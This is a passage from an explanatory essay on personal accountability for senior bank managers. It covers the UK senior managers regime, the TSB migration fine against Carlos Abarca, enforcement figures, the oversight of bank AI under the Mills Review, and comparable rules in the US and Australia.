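- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

At Tamar, the approval proves the first point and the statement of responsibilities should prove most of the third. The regulator can therefore concentrate on what the bank did and whether Reid's response was good enough. Under the section, it does not have to show that she knew about the overcharging or that the missing step would have worked, though a step with no chance of working is hardly one that anybody could reasonably expect.

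"Reasonable steps" are those a competent manager in that post would have taken at the time, given the size of the business, what she knew or should have known, how she delegated the work and how she responded to warnings. Suppose the call centre usually gets five complaints a month about arrears fees and gets 40 in March. If Reid sees the figure in April, demands an explanation and has the software corrected within three weeks, she has probably done enough, even though 4,000 customers lost money. Waiting until October would probably breach her duty, which includes taking reasonable steps to stop a breach from continuing.

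The case is harder if the figure never reached Reid. The regulator must then decide whether a competent head of retail banking would have arranged to see complaints about mortgage fees. She probably would have, because fees are an obvious source of complaints. But if the call centre had filed these complaints under "general enquiries" and its reports had been accurate for years, Reid might reasonably have trusted them. The test makes ignorance a weaker defence without treating it as proof of guilt, which is about as far as a penalty for what someone should have found out can fairly go.

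This ground applies only if the bank has broken a requirement, so the senior managers' duty is only as wide as the rules that bind the bank. If Tamar's executives ruined the bank by making foolish but permitted loans, the regulator would need to rely on some other rule, such as a general requirement to manage risk properly.

### The dispute over the burden of proof

Parliament at first made the manager prove that she had taken reasonable steps. Under the original section 66A, preserved in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* as it stood in March 2016, a senior manager was guilty of misconduct if the bank broke a requirement in her area, unless she satisfied the FCA that she had taken such steps. The Commission had recommended a similar reversal of the burden of proof, but only after the regulator had completed successful enforcement action against the bank, either by a settlement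 or with a tribunal's backing. The section that Parliament enacted in 2013 required a breach by the bank but no earlier case against it.

In October 2015 the government announced that it would drop the reversed burden, which it and both regulators had previously supported (Venkata 2016, *A change of heart*). The regime started for banks on 7 March 2016 without the reversed burden in force, so no senior manager ever had to prove her innocence under it. New legislation replaced the reversed burden with the present test on 10 May, the same day that the rest of section 66A took effect.

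The Treasury linked the change to its plan to extend the SM&CR to the whole financial industry. The extension would bring in nearly 60,000 more firms, most of them much smaller and simpler than banks. The Treasury thought the reversed burden would be disproportionate for these firms and for small lenders already covered, such as credit unions, which often rely on volunteers to fill senior posts. It estimated that credit unions had 6,450 senior managers, more than twice as many as the banks and large investment firms. It also wanted the same rules for all firms, so that none could gain by moving business to where the rules were weaker.

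This is a good reason to spare a volunteer at a credit union, but not the chief executive of a global bank. Church in Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* (2015) reproduces Lord Sharkey's proposed amendment to leave banking firms out of the change. Lord Gold objected that the amendment would create one law for large institutions and another for small ones. But regulators already make such distinctions. The SM&CR, for example, had simpler requirements for banks with assets under £250 million.

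The stronger objection was to the principle of reversing the burden of proof. Lord Gold and Lord Hunt argued that people are innocent until proven guilty, and Gold called the reversal a lazy substitute for giving regulators adequate powers to investigate. The Bishop of Southwark asked where Parliament would extend it next, perhaps to people accused of pollution or negligence. He said the Archbishop of Canterbury, who sat on the Commission, had argued against the reversal there and signed the report after losing the argument. Lord Garel-Jones said that many foreign managers would have refused to work in London. The Commission had expected such warnings and had advised the government to consider the risk that banks would relocate, but not to let it dictate policy.

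McFall replied that the new test would take regulators back to the old one that had failed them, under which they had to prove that an executive had fallen below a reasonable standard for someone in his position. He recalled asking Tracey McDermott, a senior regulator, about the losses at UBS. She told the Commission that her staff could not identify anyone culpable because there was no adequate organisational chart. According to Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers?*, other critics said that the government should at least have tried the reversed burden for a few years.

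McFall was right that the standard of reasonableness had hardly changed. But his best example, UBS, doesn't show that regulators needed a reversed burden of proof. They lacked a document showing who answered for the trader, and the statement of responsibilities and the map would have supplied that under either version of the law.

The burden of proof matters mainly where evidence is missing. Suppose banks break the rules in departments run by 100 senior managers. Records show that 50 of the managers acted reasonably and 30 did not, but there are no useful records for the other 20. The regulator can punish all 20 if the burden is reversed, and none of them under the normal burden. If half of the 20 did their jobs properly, each version gets ten cases wrong, because the reversed burden lets the regulator punish ten people unfairly and the normal burden lets ten escape.

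But the number of missing records depends on the law. A manager who must prove what she did has a strong reason to write it down, so reversing the burden of proof might have reduced the 20 to five. It might also have led managers to write many memos mainly to protect themselves. The government abandoned the idea before the two effects could be compared.

### A crime that requires a bank to fail

The Commission also recommended a new crime of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank, punishable by prison. It accepted that convictions would be hard to obtain but believed the risk of prison "would give pause for thought" to senior bankers. Fines alone would have added little, since regulators could already impose large ones without meeting the criminal standard of proof. The Commission wanted prosecutors to reserve the offence for the worst cases, such as a failure that cost taxpayers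 heavily or seriously harmed customers, and not to use it mainly on small firms where responsibility was easier to prove.

Parliament created a narrower offence in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which has applied since March 2016. A senior manager commits it if she takes or agrees to a decision that causes the bank to fail, or does not take steps she could have taken to prevent that decision. She must also have known at the time that the decision might cause the bank to fail, and her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of her. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

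The offence addresses the Orient Express defence because agreeing to the decision is enough. Every senior manager who voted for a ruinous takeover in committee could in principle be guilty. However, the prosecution must prove that each one knew of the risk, so ignorance is still an excuse here in a way that it is not under section 66A. It must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that this decision caused the failure. A bank usually fails after years of lending, borrowing and misjudging markets, and a jury would have to separate the effect of one decision from the rest.

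There is no publicly known prosecution under section 36. This is weak evidence about whether the offence deters anyone, because bank failures are rare and the offence does not apply to decisions made before 2016. Had the offence existed then, it would not have covered PPI mis-selling or LIBOR rigging unless a bank had failed as a result, however reckless the executives were.

The Commission worried, as Leveson would, that if executives might face prosecution, the public may learn little about what went wrong until the trial is over. It therefore recommended that once regulators had succeeded in civil action against a bank, prosecutors should have twelve months to decide whether to charge its senior managers.

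## What the UK regime has achieved since 2016

Regulators fined only a handful of senior managers in the SM&CR's first ten years. One of those cases shows in detail what regulators expect of a person who answers for the launch of complex software. In April 2018 the British retail bank TSB moved to a new computer system over a single weekend, and the failures that followed affected 1.9 million of its roughly 5.2 million customers. Five years later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620.

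### The letter that TSB relied on

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, but Lloyds continued to run TSB's computers. When the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB the following year, it expected to save money by moving TSB to a British version of Sabadell's own banking platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, known as SABIS, were to build, test and run it. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary before he joined TSB in October 2015. He therefore oversaw a company he had recently led. He probably understood it better than anyone else at TSB, but he also had more reason to trust it.

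Abarca's duties were clear. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS under the PRA's outsourcing rules, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable.

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no direct contracts, which made the work harder to oversee. In October 2017 TSB's board received a warning that the bank still could not tell what risks the subcontractors exposed it to. By then TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each. A report Abarca helped write found that some of the faults came from errors that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow.

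TSB had planned to migrate in November 2017 but postponed, and Abarca played a key part in that decision. The bank then publicly announced a new target of the first quarter of 2018 almost a month before it had finished the new plan. That plan soon fell behind schedule too. In January the bank's risk staff warned that migrating in April would depart from three of the 15 principles for limiting risk that Abarca had presented to the board.

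On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. SABIS wrote that a few tests were unfinished, but "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". Three of the four subcontractors SABIS considered critical had confirmed they were ready. The fourth did so on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. Most of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished work.

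Abarca passed the assurance on to the board in a single paragraph dated 17 April, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The migration would be practically impossible to reverse once TSB had switched. The memorandum recommending it was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

The customers' data moved across correctly that weekend, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did the technology in the branches. TSB greatly improved some of the digital services within three days but did not resolve every problem until December.

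### What a reasonable chief information officer would have done

The PRA used a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. It decided that TSB had broken the outsourcing rules and that Abarca had not done enough to prevent this.

| What Abarca had | What the PRA found missing |
|---|---|
| Repeated problems with the services that TSB moved early | A formal reassessment of whether SABIS could deliver the rest |
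| A letter predicting that the remaining tests would go well | A new confirmation once SABIS had finished them on 17 April |
| SABIS's account of what its subcontractors had told it | A check on whether SABIS had questioned their answers |
| Contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules | Supervision in practice as thorough as the contracts intended |

None of this required unusual technical insight. Abarca knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote to him, and he could have asked for the results before he vouched for the letter. It is less certain that asking would have prevented the disruption, because the direct causes were mostly errors in configuration, capacity and coding, and SABIS might have replied as confidently as it had the first time. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not have to prove that better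 checks would have found those errors.

Every TSB executive signed a statement that their department was ready, risk staff and internal auditors gave separate opinions, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. But the executives' statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS, which suggests that signing had become a formality. To judge whether SABIS was ready, the board relied on Abarca, Abarca relied on SABIS, and SABIS relied on its subcontractors. The Nimrod's safety case had passed between the project team and its contractors in much the same way.

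The SM&CR had been in force for two years by then, and Abarca knew exactly what he was responsible for. Naming him did not prevent the failure, and may even have encouraged his colleagues to leave SABIS to him. But afterwards the PRA could show who should have questioned the letter. The law firm Doyle Clayton concluded in *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) that statements of responsibilities matter.

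### A tenth of a year's pay

The PRA based the fine on 15% of Abarca's £777,357 income from TSB in the tax year before the migration, a percentage chosen to reflect the seriousness of the breach. It cut the resulting £116,600 by 30% because he agreed to settle. It could have increased the fine to deter others but did not think this necessary. It made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it did not ban him from the industry.

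The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million, and the FCA's penalty brought the total to £48.65 million, almost 600 times what Abarca paid. The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

Abarca's final fine was about 10.5% of one year's income, and he paid it five years after the event. An executive under pressure to keep a launch date is unlikely to ask for another postponement because of a fine so small and distant. Years under investigation and a public finding of failure probably worry her more, since they can end a career.

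### Few cases, and mostly about honesty

Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was the first senior manager to be penalised. In 2018 the FCA and PRA together fined him £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about an executive the bank had hired. He had broken the rule on skill and care that applies to almost everyone at a bank, so Doyle Clayton counts Abarca's case as the first under the conduct rules reserved for senior managers. In 2024 the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, which had taken on too much exposure to businesses connected with its owner.

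Most of the other well-known cases concern what managers told the regulators. The FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, for not reporting a tax penalty. It also fined and banned Staley for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulators' decisions, upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

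In a more recent case, reported in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600. It alleges that he failed to tell it about an American investigation and about action by the Venezuelan authorities to freeze his bank accounts. He has taken the case to the tribunal. Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch* lists the fund manager Crispin Odey among recent high-profile cases, and his challenge is still pending.

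A supervisor needs honest answers to do its job, but the old regime could already punish a chief executive for misleading it. Parliament created the SM&CR mainly to reach managers who let something go wrong in their own department, and there are few such cases beyond Abarca and Wyelands. The industry is still waiting for a really instructive case on the duty to take reasonable steps, according to Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026).

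### What the official figures count

The FCA reports that fewer than 1% of the cases it opened in 2025/26 were against individuals, but this percentage is a poor measure of how often it pursues them. It refers to cases about the minimum standards for staying authorised, most of which involve firms that have not paid a fee, sent in a return or used a permission they hold. There were around 2,600 such firms in the year, so the percentage would be small even if the FCA regularly pursued individuals.

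The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 1* (2026) reports that the regulator opened 23 formal investigations, which it calls enforcement operations, between 3 June and 31 December 2025. Six of them (26%) concerned only individuals, and others may concern individuals as well as firms.

| FCA figures | Individuals | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-standards cases opened in 2025/26 | Under 1% of cases | Over 99% of cases |
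| Under investigation in open operations, 31 March 2026 | 218 | 108 |
| Fines in 2025/26 | 18 | 7 |
| Total value of those fines | £7.0 million | £122.0 million |

Individuals received 72% of the fines but paid only 5% of the total amount. These figures are weak evidence about the SM&CR because they also include people such as insider dealers and those who run financial businesses without permission. The FCA does not count senior managers separately in its annual data.

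In answer to a freedom of information request, the FCA said it had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* by the law firm Macfarlanes. Macfarlanes expected more fines within one or two years, but few followed. BCLP's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* cites a Financial Times report that the FCA had closed around 100 investigations of all kinds without action since 2023, to clear old cases and concentrate on fewer new ones. These may include some of the 47.

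Regulators can also act before any harm is done. The FCA can restrict a senior manager's approval without her consent, for example by limiting what she may do, but it did not do so in 2024/25 or 2025/26.

### Deterrence or weakness

Latham & Watkins report that the regulators say the SM&CR has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. We cannot judge whether they are right from the number of cases. A regime that worked perfectly would never punish anyone, because every manager would take reasonable steps, but a regime that nobody feared might not punish anyone either.

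The fines alone are too rare to deter anyone. The Treasury expected banks and large investment firms to have about 3,100 senior managers, which makes a combined 21,700 years of service between the start of the regime and Abarca's fine. If one manager in a hundred ran a department badly enough each year to deserve a penalty, there would have been 217 such failures and only one fine, of £81,620. That is an average of £376 per failure. If the regime does deter managers, it must do so through something else, such as fear of an investigation or a manager's knowledge that her name is on the document.

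Fines on firms offer a better comparison than the number of cases alone. The FCA fined 16 firms in 2024/25 and seven in 2025/26, so serious breaches have not disappeared. If a fined firm is under the SM&CR, someone was normally responsible for the activity that went wrong. Either that person took reasonable steps and the firm broke the rules anyway, or the regulator decided not to pursue them. Both happen, but outsiders usually cannot tell which occurred, because the FCA rarely announces an investigation into an individual and need not explain why it closed one. The FCA could settle much of the argument by publishing an anonymous count, for each fined firm, of whether it investigated the responsible manager and why it stopped.

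The FCA's strategy also keeps the number down. According to Latham & Watkins, the regulator now brings fewer cases and picks those most likely to succeed quickly. A false statement to the FCA is relatively easy to prove. It is harder to prove that a competent manager would have asked for another test, because that is a matter of judgement and a well-paid executive can hire experts to contest it. The firm takes the six operations that concern only individuals as a sign of action against senior managers. But the FCA's examples of individual responsibility are false information, suspected fraud and misappropriation, which have little in common with trusting a supplier's letter.

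There have been few cases partly because the regulators choose which ones to bring, so the small number is better evidence of their priorities than of how managers behave. If the regulators want a manager to believe she will face consequences for neglecting her department, they will have to bring a few difficult cases and risk losing some.

### Asking managers whether they have changed

For its 2020 evaluation of the regime, the PRA surveyed the people and firms it supervises, and about 95% said that the SM&CR was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging, and it fits the idea that clear duties help even when nobody is fined. But the respondents were describing their own industry's conduct to their regulator. A manager who had only learned to keep better records could also honestly have given the same answer.

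Data on what banks did would be more convincing, though hard to interpret. Most investment firms did not come under the full regime until December 2019, so researchers can compare them with banks from 2016 to 2019. However, in those years large British banks were also separating their retail business from investment banking, and new rules delayed senior staff's bonuses. A fall in risk-taking could be the result of the regime or either of these changes. Data on pay and turnover are ambiguous too. If senior managers' pay rose after 2016, banks might have been compensating them for the risk of a penalty, or competing for the same few candidates.

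Several firms told HM Treasury in 2025 that the individual accountability rules put off international candidates, particularly Americans. These firms were asking for lighter rules, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. If they are right, the regime affects career decisions even though there have been few fines. It might be keeping away careless managers, or careful ones who do not want to answer for a large organisation they cannot fully control.

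### Halving the burden

Ministers and regulators have concluded that the regime costs too much for what it delivers. The government, FCA and PRA jointly aim to cut its regulatory burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability strong. They are doing this in two phases because the regulators can change some requirements themselves, but others are set in Acts of Parliament.

The regulators published their final rules for the first phase on 22 April 2026, the FCA in policy statement PS26/6 and the PRA in PS12/26. Some of the changes took effect on 24 April and the rest on 10 July. The new rules give firms more flexibility over when they must submit an updated statement of responsibilities, and change the thresholds above which the FCA applies its fullest version of the regime. A person whose certified roles overlap no longer needs a separate certificate for each. Simmons & Simmons dismiss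 these changes as "tweaks".

The regulators tightened one part of their guidance, under which a senior manager may breach the conduct rule used against Abarca if she does not take reasonable steps to ensure her firm gives the regulator the required information. The change fits the recent cases on openness.

The second phase is much larger. In its response of April 2026, the Treasury set out what it wants Parliament to change:

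| Requirement in the Act | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Firms certify staff below senior manager every year | Remove it, and let the regulators decide what should replace it |
| Regulators approve every senior manager in advance | Allow firms simply to notify them of some appointments |
| Firms file and update statements of responsibilities | Leave the regulators to set the requirements |
| Firms report breaches of the conduct rules and train staff in them | Leave the regulators to set the requirements |
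| Regulators have three months to decide on an application | Reduce this to two months |

The case for cutting certification is fairly good. Firms told the Treasury that the yearly checks produced thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. A few respondents thought that the checks encouraged responsibility below senior level and worried that standards would diverge, especially at smaller firms. The Treasury received 58 responses, and nearly all the organisations it lists are financial firms or bodies that represent them or their professions. They know the costs at first hand, but few respondents spoke for the customers who benefit from a well-run bank.

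Some respondents also warned that cutting too many senior management posts could leave gaps in complex groups or overload the remaining managers. The Treasury had thought it would need new legislation to let the regulators reduce the number, but it concluded that they already had this power and left the matter to them.

The change to statements of responsibilities needs more care, because Abarca's case shows how useful they are. Firms complain that they have to update the statements for temporary delegation, new reporting lines and interim cover. Each change may look minor, but duties are easily lost in a reorganisation, as they were in the US task force in Iraq. A sensible compromise would require firms to update their own records on the day of the change and send them to the regulator every few months. That would reduce the paperwork while preserving evidence of who was in charge on any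 given day.

The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, would make these changes. By 9 July it had passed its second reading and reached the committee stage. Simmons & Simmons thought it could become law before the end of the year but warned that politics might delay it. The firm expected the regulators to consult on the second phase in late 2026. The Bill mostly removes detail from the Act and lets the regulators write their own, so nobody can yet say how much of the present regime will survive. The FCA could keep statements of responsibilities as they are, or weaken them later without asking Parliament.

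Another drawback of the 50% target is that a bank can count the hours it saves on forms, but nobody has a good measure of its accountability. If a cut weakened accountability, the saving would show up within a year, but the damage might go unnoticed until another bank's computers failed and no one could say who should have checked them.

### When a bank uses AI

Banks already use AI in areas such as fraud detection. In a 2022 discussion paper, the regulators asked the industry whether one senior manager should answer for all of a firm's AI use. Most respondents did not think a separate responsibility for AI would help, because many parts of a firm use it and the uses differ so much. The regulators have left responsibility for AI with the existing senior managers.

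There is a good argument for this. Suppose Tamar Bank, the invented lender, uses an AI system to decide which customers in arrears should have a fee waived. Anna Reid, its head of retail banking, answers for those customers. If the bank also had a senior manager for AI, he and Reid could each assume the other was checking the decisions. Someone still has to answer for a model that several departments use, as Abarca did for SABIS, and at Tamar that would be the chief operating officer.

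The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model for senior managers. Mills agreed that the model still applies, but thought firms and regulators would have to work out how to use it as AI acts more independently.

Mills describes five roles a person can have when working with AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. In the third role, AI recommends and the person decides. In the fourth, AI prepares an action and the person approves it. The fifth is the observer, who monitors results while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Mills thinks existing rules work well when AI only assists, but that some work less well when people only approve or observe. Simmons & Simmons identify the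 same difficulty in Mills's discussion of the SM&CR. A manager may clearly be accountable for the system but find it hard to show that she had any meaningful control over it.

Part of the difficulty is that random checks can easily miss rare errors. Suppose Tamar's system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets ten of them badly wrong. If Reid's staff check 200 at random, they have only an 18% chance of finding any of the errors. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check about 2,600, and the bank would lose much of what it had saved by using AI. The law requires only reasonable steps, but nobody has yet said whether 200 checks would be reasonable here, or whether Reid should use another system to look for unusual decisions.

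Mills wants the FCA to clarify such questions, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee had already called for guidance on how the SM&CR applies to AI. In its *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the Senior Managers Regime to stay unchanged and the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. Examples would help more than another statement of principle, provided they include cases that a careful manager might still get wrong.

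One such case is a bank that buys its AI from another company. Mills expects firms to rely more on model suppliers, making accountability harder to trace. In the TSB case, the PRA took the position that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities, even to a company in the same group. On that reasoning, Reid could not simply accept an AI company's letter assuring her that its model was suitable. But TSB was dealing with a sister company that existed largely to serve its group, while a medium-sized bank has little influence over a large AI developer and may not be allowed to see its test results. If Reid cannot get evidence that the model is suitable from the supplier or from her own tests, the reasonable step may be to use it for something less important.

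## Three variant designs: signed accounts, shared accountability and named technology managers

The PRA fined Carlos Abarca without having to prove that he knew TSB's supplier was unready. Other laws also name a senior person but change what that person answers for or stands to lose. American executives sign their company's accounts and can go to prison for knowingly signing false ones. In Australia, several people can answer for the same part of a bank, and the bank holds back part of their bonuses for years. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a manager at a technology company can be prosecuted if the company fails to answer the regulator's questions.

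### Signing the accounts under threat of prison

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act covers every company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The chief executive and the finance chief must sign two certificates with each annual and quarterly report.

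The executives who sign the section 302 certificate state that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains nothing materially false, and that its figures fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. They must have designed these controls so that important information reaches them, checked recently that the controls work, and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. An executive who signs therefore vouches for the quality of the feedback she gets, in Leveson's sense, as well as for the figures.

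Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with its own criminal penalty. It took effect immediately, while section 302 had to wait for SEC rules, according to the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels (2002). An officer who signs knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements can go to prison for up to ten years, and one who does so "willfully" for up to twenty, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*. The maximum fine is $5 million under the US Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021). Refusing to sign may not protect an officer, because the Justice Department took the view that it could prosecute executives who filed no certificate, in a letter described by Biden (2003) in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*.

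The trial of Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under the Act, showed how hard it can be to prove what an executive knew. Scrushy had founded HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals and overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him and were blaming him to get lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

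Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. Four years later, in a civil case brought on behalf of shareholders, an Alabama judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The judge applied a lower standard of proof, and may also have found the witnesses more believable than the jury had.

Section 906 therefore gives a defence to an executive who stays ignorant, which is the weakness the banking commission found in Britain's old regime. Section 302 partly corrects this, because a chief executive who doesn't know what her finance staff are doing has probably signed a false statement about her company's controls. But the twenty-year sentence is available under section 906, and to get it a prosecutor has to prove her state of mind.

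An executive who has to sign can protect herself through sub-certification, asking the people below her to sign similar statements first. This can improve her information, since the head of a division knows its sales figures better than she does and will check them more carefully before signing. It also moves the signatures down to people with less authority. Suppose 40 division heads each sign, and each statement has a 99% chance of being correct. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. TSB's board had a similar file of assurances before its migration.

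### What a signature tells investors

Even before the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their companies' earnings. It issued the order on 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, and set a deadline of 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) treated the order as a natural experiment. If investors learned something new from a signature, a company's shares should have risen when its executives signed and fallen when the deadline passed without a signature. The paper found no significant reaction in either case. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

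*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and reached the opposite conclusion. On average, the shares of companies whose executives certified did better than the market's overall movement would have predicted. Share prices were swinging widely that summer, so a study could easily have missed a small effect or found one by chance.

Neither result settles whether signing is worthwhile, because share prices measure what investors learned, while the law is supposed to change what executives do. If a finance chief quietly corrected a doubtful figure the week before she signed, the order would have worked, but the share price might not move when she signed.

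*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer to measuring conduct. Companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their income. The study suggests that section 302 may make other companies' accounts more credible, but executives with sound accounts have less to fear from signing and may have volunteered for that reason. Once everybody has to sign, a signature no longer distinguishes the honest companies, so the law has to work by deterring executives from certifying false accounts.

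A dated signature makes clear who vouched for a statement and gives an executive a set time to ask awkward questions. It works best against someone who lies, so an offence like section 906 would probably not have covered Abarca's conduct.

### Answering jointly for the same matter

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) began in 2018, after scandals in which banks gave bad financial advice, mis-sold products and charged fees for services they never provided. It required banks to allocate specific responsibilities to senior executives (Canestrari-Soh, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, 2021). In 2023 Parliament replaced it with the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR), which the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) run jointly. FAR applied to banks from March 2024 and to insurers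 and pension trustees from March 2025 (APRA, *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)*). Some companies, which the regulators call "enhanced entities", must also file accountability statements and a map, much as British banks do (ASIC and APRA, *Financial Accountability Regime*, draft guidance, 2026).

Australian law allows shared responsibilities more readily than the SM&CR does. Every director on a bank's board is an accountable person for overseeing the bank, including non-executives who do not chair the board or a committee. People who hold the same responsibility are jointly accountable for it.

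Suppose the heads of lending and operations at an Australian bank both answer for requests from customers who cannot repay their loans, and 3,000 requests pile up unanswered. The head of lending cannot say that the backlog was the head of operations' responsibility alone, because each of them answers for the whole job. A regulator can ask each of them what he did when the backlog began to grow. If one demanded more staff every week and the other never looked at the figures, the consequences for them should differ greatly.

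The volunteer's dilemma shows how this arrangement can weaken the incentive to act. In the earlier example, a manager lost 30 and gained 10 by stopping work, so an expected penalty of 30 would be enough to make her act if everyone else relied on her. Now add a second manager who shares the duty, faces the same penalty and cannot consult her. In the symmetric equilibrium, each manager does not stop work with probability c/(b + s) = 30/(10 + 30) = 75%. The chance that neither does is 0.75², or 56%, so a penalty that would always make a lone manager act now fails more than half the time. The expected penalty would have to reach 290 to reduce the failure rate to 1%.

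Executives who meet every week can agree on who will act, so real companies should do much better than this. A second person may also notice what the first one missed. If two managers each independently miss one hazard in twenty, both will miss only one in 400. Joint accountability therefore suits hazards that are hard to spot. It is more dangerous when everyone has seen the problem but nobody wants to be the one to cancel the launch.

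APRA's recent action over Xinja Bank shows that sharing a duty across a board does not necessarily protect its members. Xinja was a digital bank that announced in December 2020 that it would return its customers' deposits and give up its licence. In 2025 APRA disqualified two of its directors for failing to meet their obligations as accountable persons. Nixon, McInnes and colleagues (2025), in *From theory to enforcement*, call the decision a significant milestone. The bank had closed before the FAR existed, and the disqualifications came almost five years after its announcement, about as long as it took to fine Abarca.

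### A bonus that arrives years late

Australian law has a quicker sanction than disqualification. A bank must delay part of each accountable person's bonus, and reduce it if the person fails to meet their obligations. This reduction is called malus. Sheedy, an Australian professor of risk governance, presents it in her lecture slides as a way to deal with poor risk outcomes.

Suppose an executive earns a salary of A$700,000 and a bonus of A$500,000 each year, and her bank defers 40% of every bonus for four years. After four years the bank is holding A$800,000 of her money, two-thirds of her annual income. Abarca's fine was about a tenth of his annual income. The bank can also decline to pay the deferred money without winning a case in court or recovering money she has already spent.

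The weakness is that the bank makes the decision. Directors may be reluctant to cut the pay of a colleague they appointed, especially if the cut amounts to admitting that the bank broke the law. The threat of withholding a bonus has no effect on non-executive directors who don't receive one. Banks may also judge people only by results, which has the drawbacks that Lerner and Tetlock describe.

### How Australian executives responded

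*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether such a regime changes behaviour. The study combined a survey with 41 interviews, held at 15 organisations with accountable persons and people who reported to them. The BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, which encouraged them to manage risk more diligently. The paper links this change to slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking, as laboratory experiments on accountability would predict.

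The study is valuable because the participants were executives doing their real jobs. Some also worked in risk, compliance and assurance, so they could describe their colleagues' behaviour as well as their own feelings. But the study has no comparison group of banks without the regime, and it cannot separate the effect of written duties from that of deferred pay or joint accountability. Canestrari-Soh summed up the BEAR as working "for now", and executives may well take less notice of a rule once it is familiar.

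In an account of the early findings, Sheedy reported that people registered as accountable felt the most accountable, though this could partly reflect their seniority. She also reported that executives who felt more accountable did not report excessive stress, a useful finding for anyone who worries that personal accountability will wear managers out. Stress was associated instead with a poor risk culture, in which executives saw a gap between what the organisation said it valued and how it behaved.

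In 2026 the Australian regulators, like the British ones, proposed to reduce the paperwork. The regime covers about 4,500 accountable persons, according to ASIC (2026). Companies currently have to match a list of "key functions" to accountable persons, and one proposal would remove that list from the regulators' rules and guidance (Gilbert + Tobin, *APRA and ASIC commence consultation on streamlining FAR administration*). Companies' maps would also no longer have to show each accountable person's direct reports.

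The second change should do little harm, since junior reporting lines change constantly and a regulator can ask for them. Dropping the list of functions is riskier in a regime that allows shared accountability. A fixed list makes a company look for someone responsible for each function, and that search can reveal that two executives each thought the other was responsible.

### A manager named to answer questions

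The senior manager's offence in Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers a much smaller duty. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a platform an information notice, a legally binding demand for information. Under section 103, Ofcom may require the company to name in its reply a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure the company complies. The company must tell that manager, and the notice must explain the possible consequences for her.

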